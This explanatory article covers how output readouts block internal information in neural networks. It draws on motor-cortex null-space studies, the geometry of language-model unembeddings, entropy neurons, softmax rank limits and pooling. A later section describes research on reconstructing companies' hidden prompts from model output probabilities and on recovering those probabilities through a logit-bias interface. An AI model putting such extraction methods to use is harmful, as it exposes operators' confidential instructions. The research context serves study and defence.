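# How output bottlenecks limit which internal information can steer behavior

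## What is a readout, and how can a network hold information its output never shows?

A readout is the operation that turns a neural network's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, into something outside the network, such as a word, a score, or a decision. After processing a question, a language model holds thousands of numbers for each word of it at each layer, but the readout produces only one word or piece of a word. Many different internal states lead to the same word, so a readout is usually also an output bottleneck, meaning that it passes some of the information in the network and blocks the rest.

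Researchers can often recover a fact from a model's internal numbers even when the model's answer omits or contradicts it. Such a finding is hard to interpret on its own because the information may be an unused leftover from an earlier computation, or it may have no effect now but a large one ten words later. Telling these cases apart requires using geometry to work out what a given readout can pass, then running experiments to find out what the network does with the rest.

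### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A forward pass is the computation that produces one new token.

The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each one. This vector is the first hidden state at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the current hidden state and adds the result back to it. Each position therefore has a running sum, called the residual stream, that continues through all the layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions by bringing in a weighted mix of what the current and earlier positions hold. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

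After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each token's row with the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next pass begins.

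Only the state at the last position goes through the unembedding to pick the next token. The states at other positions can affect that token only through attention. The state after the final layer feeds only the unembedding, so any information the unembedding discards from it cannot affect the output. States at earlier layers feed all the layers above them, at their own position and, through attention, at every later position.

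Pooling, the other common readout, combines the hidden states at many positions into a single vector. It is used in classifiers that sort reviews into favorable and unfavorable, and in embedding models that turn a document into one vector for a search engine. The model may take the mean of the hidden states, their maximum in each coordinate, a weighted average, or just the hidden state at the last position. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often use the last position and then apply a matrix with a single row, which reduces a whole conversation to one number. Pooling also loses information, since changes at different positions can cancel in the average.

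### Three coordinates and two tokens

For example, suppose the normalized final hidden state has three coordinates, h = (3, 1, 5), and the vocabulary has two tokens. Token a has the readout row (1, 0, 0) and token b has (0, 1, 0). The logit of token a is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 5 × 0 = 3, and the logit of token b is 1. The softmax gives token a about 88% of the probability and token b about 12%.

The third coordinate, 5, is the largest number in the state, but it doesn't affect either logit. Changing it to 0 or −40 would leave both logits the same. A linear readout's null space is the set of vectors that can be added to the state without changing the output. Here it is the line of all vectors (0, 0, t). In general, if W is the readout matrix, h is the state and n is any vector with Wn = 0, then W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh, so adding any multiple of n to the state leaves the output unchanged.

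If we change the row of token b to (0, 1, 0.5), its logit becomes 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and b overtakes a with about 62% of the probability. The hidden state is the same as before, but a modest change in the readout lets the 5 it already contained determine which token is most likely. A readout blocks information in its own null space, but a different readout, or the same one after further training, may pass it.

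How much a readout blocks depends first on how many independent rows it has. If a reward model has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a single output row, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the score. A language model's unembedding has far more rows than the hidden state has coordinates, so directions that only faintly affect the output matter more than directions that don't affect it at all.

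### Decodable, expressed, used

Suppose the third coordinate is 5 whenever the sentence the model has just processed is true and −5 whenever it is false. A researcher who suspects this can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. Researchers usually collect states from many sentences with known labels, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the others. In this example, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would make no errors.

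Information is decodable when a specified probe or other reader can recover it from the hidden states. It is expressed when it is visible in the preferences of the model's own readout. It is used when changing it inside the model changes the model's behavior. With the original rows for a and b, the truth of the sentence is decodable but, at least at this readout, neither expressed nor used. With the altered row, it is decodable, expressed and used. A true sentence gives logits of 3 for a and 3.5 for b, so the model favors b, while a false one gives 3 and −1.5, so the model favors a.

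Information can also have some of these properties without the others in less obvious ways. Suppose the first coordinate also tracks the truth of the sentence, so that the model's choice of token expresses it. A probe on the third coordinate still decodes the truth, but editing that coordinate does nothing because the readout uses the copy in the first coordinate. Or suppose a model plays twenty questions with a secret word from its instructions. The word may never rank high among the tokens the model favors, but the model still uses it to answer, so replacing the word's internal representation with another word's should change the yes and no answers.

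A probe is also a readout, but one that a researcher chooses. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden state, but not that any later part of the model extracts it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing the hidden state and observing the output.

### A motor cortex that prepares and a muscle that stays quiet

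Neuroscientists worked out this geometry before it became a concern for language models, while trying to explain why an arm stays still as the brain prepares to move it. In the standard experiment, a monkey sees a target, waits for a signal and then reaches. During the wait, neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) and the neighboring dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) already fire in patterns that depend on the target. Both areas send fibers to the spinal cord, yet the muscles do not contract. The traditional explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to cross the threshold for movement. Other researchers looked for inhibitory neurons that act as a gate. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* reported few or no such neurons in its recordings and suggested that many different patterns in PMd might evoke exactly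 the same activity in M1, which would make a gate unnecessary.

If two neurons drive one muscle with equal weight, and one fires ten more spikes per second while the other fires ten fewer, the muscle's total input is unchanged. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, tested for this kind of cancellation and found that, while the monkey held still, changes in motor cortical activity did cancel at the level of the muscles. They called patterns that cancel "output-null" and patterns that reach the muscles "output-potent". The same kind of cancellation between PMd and M1 largely explained why preparatory activity in PMd appears only weakly in M1.

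*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary on that paper, describes the method. The monkeys reached along straight and curved paths. The experimenters condensed the recorded firing into principal components, the few combined patterns that account for most of the variation, and used regression to fit a matrix W so that W times the neural activity reproduced the muscle activity during movement. When they applied the same W to neural activity from the waiting period, the result was close to zero, and most of the variance in that period lay in the null space of W. Activity in this null space corresponds to the third coordinate of the worked example, with muscles in place of tokens.

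Lebedev doubted that this explained the quiet muscles. The linear map from neurons to output is mathematically the same as the "population vector" that Apostolos Georgopoulos and his coworkers introduced in the 1980s, which adds up each neuron's preferred direction weighted by its firing rate. In a very similar task, Georgopoulos's group had found that the population vector pointed toward the target during the wait, so some of the waiting activity did lie in output-potent directions. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at the center, whereas Georgopoulos's could look where they liked, and both gaze and attention alter firing in these areas. The supposed null space might therefore hold signals about gaze and attention rather than a mechanism for holding back movement. Lebedev acknowledged that eye position could equally have contaminated the older result instead.

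His other, more fundamental objection is that regression weights are not connections. Neurons and muscles may correlate because a common source drives both, and a map fitted to one phase of a task might well give meaningless results in another. A language model is much easier to study than a monkey here, because W_U is part of the model and anyone with access to the weights can compute exactly what it blocks.

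### Later evidence from monkeys and mice

Part of the answer to Lebedev came from an experiment where the researchers built the readout themselves. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) connected 85 to 94 neural units in the motor cortex of each of three monkeys to a computer cursor. Of the ten dimensions that captured most of the shared activity, they wired two to the cursor's velocity, which made the other eight output-null.

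Activity in those eight dimensions varied with the cursor movement. The best predictions of this null activity came from assuming that each output-potent pattern occurs with the same distribution of null activity as it did under an earlier wiring. Their error relative to the observed distributions was 13.4%, where the limited data allowed about 6.7% at best. Drawing null activity from what the monkey had produced before, independently of the cursor movement, gave an error of 23.8%, and assuming that the brain keeps spiking low gave 73.2%. So a direction can have no effect on the output and still be tied, through the rest of the network, to directions that affect it. Hennig and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much separate computation the null space can host.

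Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found that preparation and movement use largely separate dimensions of neural activity in natural reaching. This also revises the 2014 picture, in which Kaufman's group had assumed that preparation takes place inside the larger space of movement activity and only avoids a few dimensions that drive the muscles. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, and compared 300 milliseconds of preparation with 300 milliseconds around the reach. Most neurons were active in both periods, but how similarly two neurons behaved in one period barely predicted how similarly they behaved in the other (R² of 0.11 and 0.09). The ten main dimensions of preparation captured very little of the movement activity, and the reverse was also true. The overlap was smaller than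 between random dimensions drawn from the same data, and smaller than in any of four existing models. The two subspaces were still linked, since a simple linear map carried the preparatory state into the movement that followed.

This makes the separation stronger than Kaufman's group had proposed, but it weakens one piece of their evidence. If there is little activity in nearly all the movement dimensions during preparation, almost any map fitted to movement will give nearly zero during the wait, whether or not it resembles the real wiring. Elsayed and colleagues warn more generally that a decoder trained in one period is a poor guide to another when the subspaces differ. The same caution applies to probes. Stimulation experiments have since supplied some of the causal evidence that regression could not. In these experiments, disturbing the motor cortex changed the reach only to the extent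 that it moved the neural state within the subspace of the task's own dynamics.

Preparatory activity also appears when an animal is not made to wait, which suggests that it is not an artifact of enforced waiting. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (Lara, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) compared reaches after an imposed delay with reaches that the monkey started when it chose and with fast, undelayed interceptions of a moving target. Preparatory activity came before movement activity in all three cases, though by only a few tens of milliseconds in the interceptions. In the self-timed reaches it grew until the arm moved, the opposite of what one would expect from a signal that suppresses movement. These results do not rule out the gaze objection.

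The separation also appears in mice. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded 15,406 units across 51 brain regions of mice that licked a spout when a moving pattern sped up. In the regions they could analyze this way, activity before the lick stayed in movement-null directions, which are orthogonal to those that match activity in the nuclei driving the mouth and tongue. It moved into the matching directions shortly after the lick began. Outside the early visual system, evidence about the pattern's speed accumulated mainly along the leading movement-null direction, so a large part of the brain could carry the evidence while the animal sat still.

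Preparation for eye movements does not fit the null-space account. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that controls smooth pursuit, the tracking of a moving object. Preparatory activity there ran along directions that predicted movement, even while the eyes were still. They propose that the area's output sets a gain, a factor that multiplies incoming visual motion. While nothing moves, the factor multiplies zero and has no visible effect. To test this, they showed monkeys the same 50-millisecond pulse of motion at different moments of the wait. The eyes responded more to later pulses, matching the rise in preparatory firing seen in separate recordings. Information can therefore be present without affecting the output either because it lies in a null space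 or because it multiplies an absent input, and inspecting a linear readout would not reveal the second mechanism.

The blocking may not happen at a single stage. *Mapping neural subspace dynamics*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the mouse neurons running directly from motor cortex to the medulla and spinal cord carry both null and potent activity, much as the surrounding cortex does. The medulla retains some null signals and filters out others.

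### Silent now, decisive later

In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) simulated a network of 200 model neurons that drives a two-jointed arm through a linear readout of two torques. They constrained the readout so that the starting state of every reach lay in its null space. Each starting state was therefore "immediately" null, meaning it produced no torque at first, but it determined the entire reach that followed because the network's dynamics carried it into directions that affect the readout. Some other changes to the starting state altered later neural activity but always cancelled at the readout, and others died out inside the network. Although the readout had only two outputs, about eight directions of the starting state mattered to the movement.

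A transformer has comparable dynamics across its layers and the tokens it has yet to write. Information blocked at one readout may therefore still affect the output, if a later layer turns it into something the unembedding passes or attention carries it forward to a later token. Someone who reads only the model's text can't see information that stays blocked, and learns of the rest only after it has shaped an output. A probe can detect this information sooner, if someone knows what to train the probe on, but it will also pick up a lot of information the model never uses.

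## Which directions in the final hidden state can change the next token?

In the two-token example, one coordinate of the hidden state had no effect on either logit. In a real language model, nearly every direction in the state changes some of the logits, but most directions make no difference to a given choice between tokens. Some directions that hardly change the logits can still reverse a choice or lower the chosen token's probability.

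### Only the differences between logits count

Write ℓ_a for the logit of token a. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by e^c, so the probabilities stay the same. Only differences between logits matter, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e^(ℓ_a − ℓ_b). If w_a is the unembedding's row for token a and h is the normalized final hidden state, then, leaving out any constant biases,

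ℓ_a − ℓ_b = w_a · h − w_b · h = (w_a − w_b) · h.

A change to the final hidden state h can shift the odds between tokens a and b only if part of it lies along w_a − w_b, the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. A direction that raises every logit equally has no effect on the next-token probabilities. Before analyzing an unembedding matrix, researchers usually remove this shared shift by subtracting the average row from every row, which is called centering.

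Suppose a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and compares the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D. The differences between A's logit and each of the other three determine all the remaining differences. The relative scores therefore depend on the state only through the three directions w_B − w_A, w_C − w_A and w_D − w_A. In general, at most k − 1 directions determine the relative scores of k candidate tokens. If the state has 4,096 coordinates, changing it along any of the 4,093 independent directions orthogonal to these three doesn't affect the relative scores of the four letters. On average, only 3/4,096, or 0.07%, of the squared length of a random change to the state lies in the space spanned by the three directions.

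These three directions depend on the answer letters and are the same for every question. If the model answers with a city name instead, different rows and directions matter. A direction that doesn't change the letters' scores relative to each other may still raise or lower all four relative to the rest of the vocabulary. If it lowers them enough, the model may start its answer with "The" instead of a letter. A test that compares only the four letter scores would not detect this.

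In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to Gemma4-12B-it, a model that takes text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. Its hidden states have 3,840 coordinates, and the rows for the ten digits, once centered, span nine dimensions. The researchers gave the model additions and subtractions with results below 100. At layer 43 of 48, they searched for a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping the coordinates of two problems would swap the model's answers. In the subspaces they found, the swap worked in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem was given as text or an image.

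They then split the 22 dimensions into nine that distinguish the digits' rows and 13 that do not. The 13 still encoded the number, and their geometry was enough to identify values held out from the fitting 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Yet swapping them barely changed the digit the model was about to write and instead affected the following digit. Five layers remained after the swap, so the model had some opportunity to move this information into dimensions that could change the current digit, but it mostly did not.

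The 13 directions don't change the digits' logits relative to each other, but they may well change the logits of thousands of other tokens. Finding directions that hardly affect any token requires looking at the whole unembedding.

### Strong and weak directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts the directions of the state by how far they move the logits of the vocabulary as a whole. Take a step of length one from the normalized state and measure how far the list of logits moves, as the square root of the summed squared changes. The direction with the largest effect is the first singular direction, v₁, and the size of its effect is the first singular value, σ₁. The second singular direction has the largest effect among those perpendicular to the first, and the process continues until no directions are left. In symbols,

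W = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where W is the centered unembedding and each aᵢ is a list of one number per token, giving the pattern in which the logits move. A step of length ε along vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ.

A direction with a singular value of exactly zero is in the null space. The unembedding of Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, so a null direction would have to be perpendicular to all 128,256 centered rows. Training rarely produces an exact null direction, so the null space is usually only approximate.

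Models differ in how close they come to having a true null space at the output. GPT-2 Small's final hidden state has 768 coordinates, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th. This leaves roughly a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this an effective null space in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helps create it by encouraging redundancy. They compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

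Other models have no such cliff, so researchers choose a cutoff. Nicola Cancedda (2024) defined the dark space, or dark subspace, as the span of the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses the same definition, which gives 205 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The cutoff is a convention. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and found that the singular values change smoothly across it. The mean squared singular value below the cutoff was 0.31 to 0.41 times the mean over all directions. Taking square roots shows that a step in the dark subspace moves the logits a little more than half as far as a step of the same size in a typical direction, so "dark" overstates how weak these directions are in these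 models.

### When a weak direction reverses the choice

How much a logit change affects the next token depends on how likely the affected tokens already are. Suppose a model has read "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" 50% each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes these probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same changes to two tokens that each have a one-in-a-million chance would barely affect the output. A direction's singular value doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts every token equally. Several methods for interpreting, editing and compressing models still assume that a change that barely moves the logits barely matters.

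Xu, who gave the example, also measured how often this matters. For 1,024 web documents per model, Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in randomly chosen subspaces. In all ten models, the change in the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. It changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

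This happens because likely tokens differ from one another along these directions more than tokens in the vocabulary at large do. Much of this effect comes from common tokens differing this way in general. The share of the difference between two tokens that lies in the weakest 5% of directions is 7 to 11 times as large when the pair is drawn according to frequency as when it is drawn evenly from the vocabulary. For the two leading candidates in a given context, the share is a further 1.3 to 1.6 times as large. A vocabulary contains many rare tokens, and if they hardly differ along some direction, its singular value is small even when the direction separates "cup" from "glass".

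Removing the strongest 5% of directions hurt predictions at least as much as removing the weakest 5% in nine of the ten models, so these results don't show that the weakest directions matter most overall. In a typical document, removing the weakest 5% did no more damage than a random change of the same size to the hidden state. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the damage beyond that of the random change. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test what these directions do in middle layers, where Cancedda linked them to the way attention heads idle.

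Finding information in the directions with the smallest 5% of the unembedding's singular values is poor evidence that the information cannot reach the output. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in model output, calls the directions with zero singular values the "reasoning subspace" and treats their content as something the unembedding filters out. In practice it has to use the smallest singular values, by default the bottom 5%. In its evaluation, removing these directions left the top-ranked tokens mostly in place. Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B with the same choice of directions but different prompts and scoring, and the top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length.

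### Directions that change the model's confidence

Even a direction that the unembedding maps to zero can change the next-token probabilities. The model normalizes the final hidden state before applying the unembedding, so if a component along that direction makes the state longer, normalization shrinks everything else in it.

Suppose the visible part of the state, meaning the part that affects the logits, has length 3, and normalization scales every state to length 1. (The standard length is larger in practice, but only the ratio matters here.) On its own, the visible part ends up with length 1. Now add a dark part of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole state has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalization divides by 5 instead of 3, and the visible part ends up with length 3/5 = 0.6. This multiplies every logit by 0.6. If the top token's logit was 5 above the runner-up's and all other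 tokens have negligible probability, the gap falls to 3 and the top token's probability falls from 0.993 to 0.953.

The tokens keep their order, so greedy decoding produces the same text as before, but sampling picks the rival token 4.7% of the time instead of 0.7%. The dark part acts as a gain on the logits, much like the gain that Darlington and Lisberger proposed for the monkey's eye movements.

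Language models have neurons that work this way. A neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons whose vectors are long but have little effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so it should shrink these vectors unless they do something useful. They studied six of these neurons, called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. All six write almost entirely into the dozen weakest directions.

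To test whether entropy neurons act through normalization, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the test with the normalization's scaling factor held at its original value. The two measurements agreed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons, freezing the factor removed a large part of the effect. Normalization accounted for around 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so it is a less complete explanation for those two. Later evidence supports the explanation, at least for GPT-2. Xu cites work by Baroni and colleagues, who removed normalization from GPT-2 models by further training and found that disabling the entropy neurons no longer affected the error.

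The neurons appear to hedge against confident mistakes. One of them becomes active when a passage appears in GPT-2 Small's input for the second time and the model can predict the next token by copying. Holding the neuron at its average from the first occurrence cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming overconfident. In another text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity limited the loss from that mistake. When the model is right, the same neuron makes its predictions slightly worse.

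Only some of the weak directions have this function. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of the learned directions near the null space changed the output's entropy far more than random directions did, apparently through normalization. Removing others had a negligible effect.

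Entropy neurons also seem to do more than set the model's confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, disabling entropy neurons switches the answer between the prompt's version and the learned one more often than disabling random neurons does. Rescaling all the logits can't by itself change the top token, except through the influence of constant biases. So if the top answer changes, the neurons probably also affect the logits directly, which would fit the large direct share in Pythia and Gemma.

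### Outputs that no hidden state can produce

A narrow unembedding also restricts which outputs are possible. All the logits come from one state of d numbers, so they can't vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) expresses this as a limit on rank, the number of independent rows in a table.

The true next-token probabilities can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, where each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the token comes next. A model produces a table of logits of the same shape by taking the dot product of each context's final hidden state with each token's row of the unembedding. Each hidden state has d numbers, so the model's table has rank at most d. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the probabilities, and using this can lower the rank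 the model needs by at most one. So if the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good its layers are.

That real language has such a high rank is a hypothesis, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues argued for it on the grounds that a word's likely continuations depend on context in very particular ways. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on American history. They also reasoned that if a few hundred basic patterns could generate all these distributions, linguists should have some idea of what the patterns are.

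They addressed this by computing several softmax distributions from different hidden states and averaging the probabilities. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is not linear, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the hidden states first would not help, because the result would again be a single state of d numbers. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the method reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token. This fits the hypothesis, but a mixture might help for other reasons. Models then had a few hundred dimensions, while current ones have thousands.

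In an extreme case, a token can never come first. Take a state with two coordinates and four tokens with the rows

A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2), C = (−1, −2), D = (0.5, 0).

The vectors for A, B and C form a triangle, and D's vector lies inside it. D's vector equals half of A's plus a quarter of B's plus a quarter of C's, so for every state, D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so D never has the highest logit outright. Even the state (1, 0), which points in the same direction as D's vector, gives A a logit of 2 and D only 0.5. The highest probability D can reach is about 26%, when A has 37%. Sampling can still produce D, but a program that always takes the top token never will.

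Any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, can never have the highest score. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, also counted the possible rankings. With four tokens and two coordinates, only 12 of the 24 orderings can occur. With three coordinates, all 24 can. This fits the k − 1 rule, since four tokens need three directions for their scores to vary freely.

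One study tested 143 translation models and seven language models for tokens that no hidden state can put first. For each token, it used a quick search to find a state that puts that token first. When the search failed, it used a slower method that either finds such a state or proves that none exists. Thirteen of the translation models had tokens that could never come first, mostly rare or garbled vocabulary entries. None of the language models had any. Few tokens get trapped inside the hull because a hull in hundreds of dimensions can have a huge number of corners.

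The rank limit also constrains the top token's probability less than it sounds. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. If all the rows lie on a circle, each is a corner of the hull, so a state that points at one of them puts that token first. As the state grows longer, the token's probability rises from an equal share towards 1. A normalized state has a fixed length, but a dark component can shorten its visible part, as with the entropy neurons.

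A small d prevents the model from setting the probabilities of all the other tokens independently at the same time. Godey and Artzi consider this less serious than the unembedding's effect on training, where it discards most of the error signal passing back to the earlier layers. Designers can also add a second route to the output. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a component that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token from that position, so part of the prediction no longer depends on a fixed matrix.

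### The full list of probabilities and the single token

A state with 4,096 coordinates produces more than 100,000 probabilities, so the list contains the state's information many times over. Taking logarithms makes this explicit, since the sum in the softmax cancels:

log p_a − log p_b = (w_a − w_b) · h.

Choosing one reference token b and 4,096 other tokens gives 4,096 linear equations for the 4,096 coordinates of h. Someone who has the unembedding can solve them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that, even without the unembedding, one can obtain h multiplied by an unknown but fixed matrix. A linear probe can work just as well on this transformed state, because its weights can compensate for the matrix.

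The equations have to be independent, and some tokens have nearly dependent rows, so Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum and chose them at random. Limited precision also makes the state harder to recover, because solving for it magnifies rounding errors, most of all in the weakest directions. The effect should be small where the weakest singular values are about half the usual size, but GPT-2's dozen near-zero directions would be much harder to recover.

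Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before a user's message, from the recovered states. It reproduced 24% of test prompts exactly using one generation step from Llama 2 Chat, and 51% using 64 steps, presumably because some parts of a prompt have little effect on the output until they become relevant to the text being generated. So even when an outsider can recover the entire final hidden state at one position, that state is far from a complete record of the preceding text.

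A single sampled token carries much less information than the final hidden state. Qwen3's unembedding has 151,936 rows, and a choice among that many options conveys at most log₂(151,936) ≈ 17.2 bits. Storing the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much, although many of those bits may be redundant. A token conveys the full 17.2 bits only if a reader considers all tokens equally likely beforehand and the hidden state completely determines which one is chosen. Tokens in ordinary text convey less because the text is far more predictable and random sampling adds noise to the choice.

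In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities at later positions. Far from the replaced word, the difference between the two distributions fell towards zero on the usual measure, which gives most weight to likely tokens. Yet many of the binary digits in the probabilities still differed, mainly those of unlikely tokens. The unembedding had therefore preserved some information about the early word, but mainly in the probabilities of tokens that are almost never sampled.

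The same researchers trained one model to reconstruct prompts from Llama-2 Chat's full list of probabilities and another to reconstruct them from a single text that Llama-2 Chat had written. The first reproduced 23% of the prompts exactly and scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording. The second reproduced none exactly but still recovered much of the wording, with an overlap score of 65.

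However, users can sometimes recover the probabilities from an interface that returns only text. Some companies let users add a bias to any token's logit and ask for the most probable token. A user can then search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most probable, which equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. Morris and colleagues repeated this for every token and reconstructed the whole distribution from single-token answers.

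## What is lost when many positions are pooled into one vector?

The unembedding works on one hidden state at a time, while pooling compresses the hidden states of a whole text into one vector. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, pooling reduces about 4.1 million numbers to 4,096, and which information is kept depends on the pooling rule.

### Five pooling rules

Take a single coordinate of the hidden state and a text with three positions, where that coordinate has the values (1, 5, 3).

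Mean pooling gives 3 for (1, 5, 3), (5, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 3), so it discards the order of the states and any variation across positions that sums to zero. For example, raising one position by 2 and lowering another by 2 leaves the mean unchanged. With n positions, n − 1 of every n independent directions lie in the null space, which is 99.9% of them for a text of 1,000 tokens. The mean can still reflect word order, because a transformer's states depend on the preceding words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" generally produce different states and different means.

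The mean also dilutes local signals. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 10 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.01. If the other values instead vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.03, three times the signal. A probe that easily detects the signal at that one token could miss it after averaging, which is a problem for safety monitors that average over long conversations.

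Sum pooling keeps the 10, but the random variation grows to about 32, so the signal is no easier to detect. For texts of a fixed length, the sum and the mean have the same null space. The only difference is that the sum also depends on the number of positions, so (3, 3) and (3, 3, 3) have the same mean but sums of 6 and 9.

Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across all positions. A signal of 10 stays 10, while the largest of 999 random values is usually a little above 3. But everything below the maximum is lost. The values (1, 5, 3) and (5, 5, 5) both give 5, a signal of −10 disappears, and one spurious spike anywhere in the text determines the result. The maxima of different coordinates can also come from different tokens, so the pooled vector may combine features that never occurred together.

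In attention pooling, the model scores each position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average. If one important token scores 6.9 above each of the 999 others, it gets about half the total weight, so its value of 10 contributes about 5 to the average. If all the scores are equal, attention pooling is the same as taking the mean, and the token contributes only 0.01. A rare signal therefore gets through only if training has led the scoring step to give it a high score.

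Last-position pooling discards every state except the final one. For example, it gives 3 for the sequences (1, 5, 3), (5, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 3). A signal at any other position affects the pooled vector only if attention carried it to the last position in an earlier layer.

### Why linear pooling can't improve on the mean

Graph neural networks process molecules and other structures made of connected nodes. An encoder gives each node a hidden state based on its neighbors, and a readout combines these states into one vector. The nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so the result should not depend on their order. In *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) proved that every linear readout that ignores order depends only on the mean of the hidden states.

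Let f be any linear readout with this property. The values (1, 5, 3) have six orderings, and f gives the same result for all of them, so f(1, 5, 3) equals the average of the six results. Because f is linear, that average equals f applied to the average of the six orderings, which is (3, 3, 3). Hence f(1, 5, 3) = f(3, 3, 3). In general, if M is the table of node states and πM is the same table with its rows in another order,

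f(M) = f( (1/n!) Σ πM ),

where the sum runs over all n! orderings. Averaging over the orderings replaces each node's state with the mean state. A richer encoder can change the mean, but any differences between nodes that cancel in it are lost.

One remedy is a readout that uses each graph's symmetries, meaning the ways of renumbering its nodes that leave the connections unchanged, to split the table of node states into components. In a ring of six nodes, for instance, one component alternates between positive and negative around the ring. The readout then computes nonlinear summaries of each component, such as its length, in which positive and negative values don't cancel as they would in a sum.

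Talhi and colleagues first compared standard pooling with the new readout on 36 pairs of different graphs that standard graph networks cannot tell apart, using untrained encoders. Standard pooling gave nearly identical vectors for the two graphs in every pair, while the new readout separated 33 pairs. With trained networks, standard pooling stayed at chance on a larger benchmark of such pairs, and the new readout reached 90% accuracy.

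These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. One of the test families compares a ring with two smaller rings. Every node in either graph has two neighbors and starts with the same features, so a standard encoder gives all the nodes the same state, and averaging has no differences to erase. The new readout can separate the graphs because it computes their symmetries itself, which adds information that the encoder never had. The lack of that information also explains why standard nonlinear readouts failed on these graphs, although the theorem covers only linear ones.

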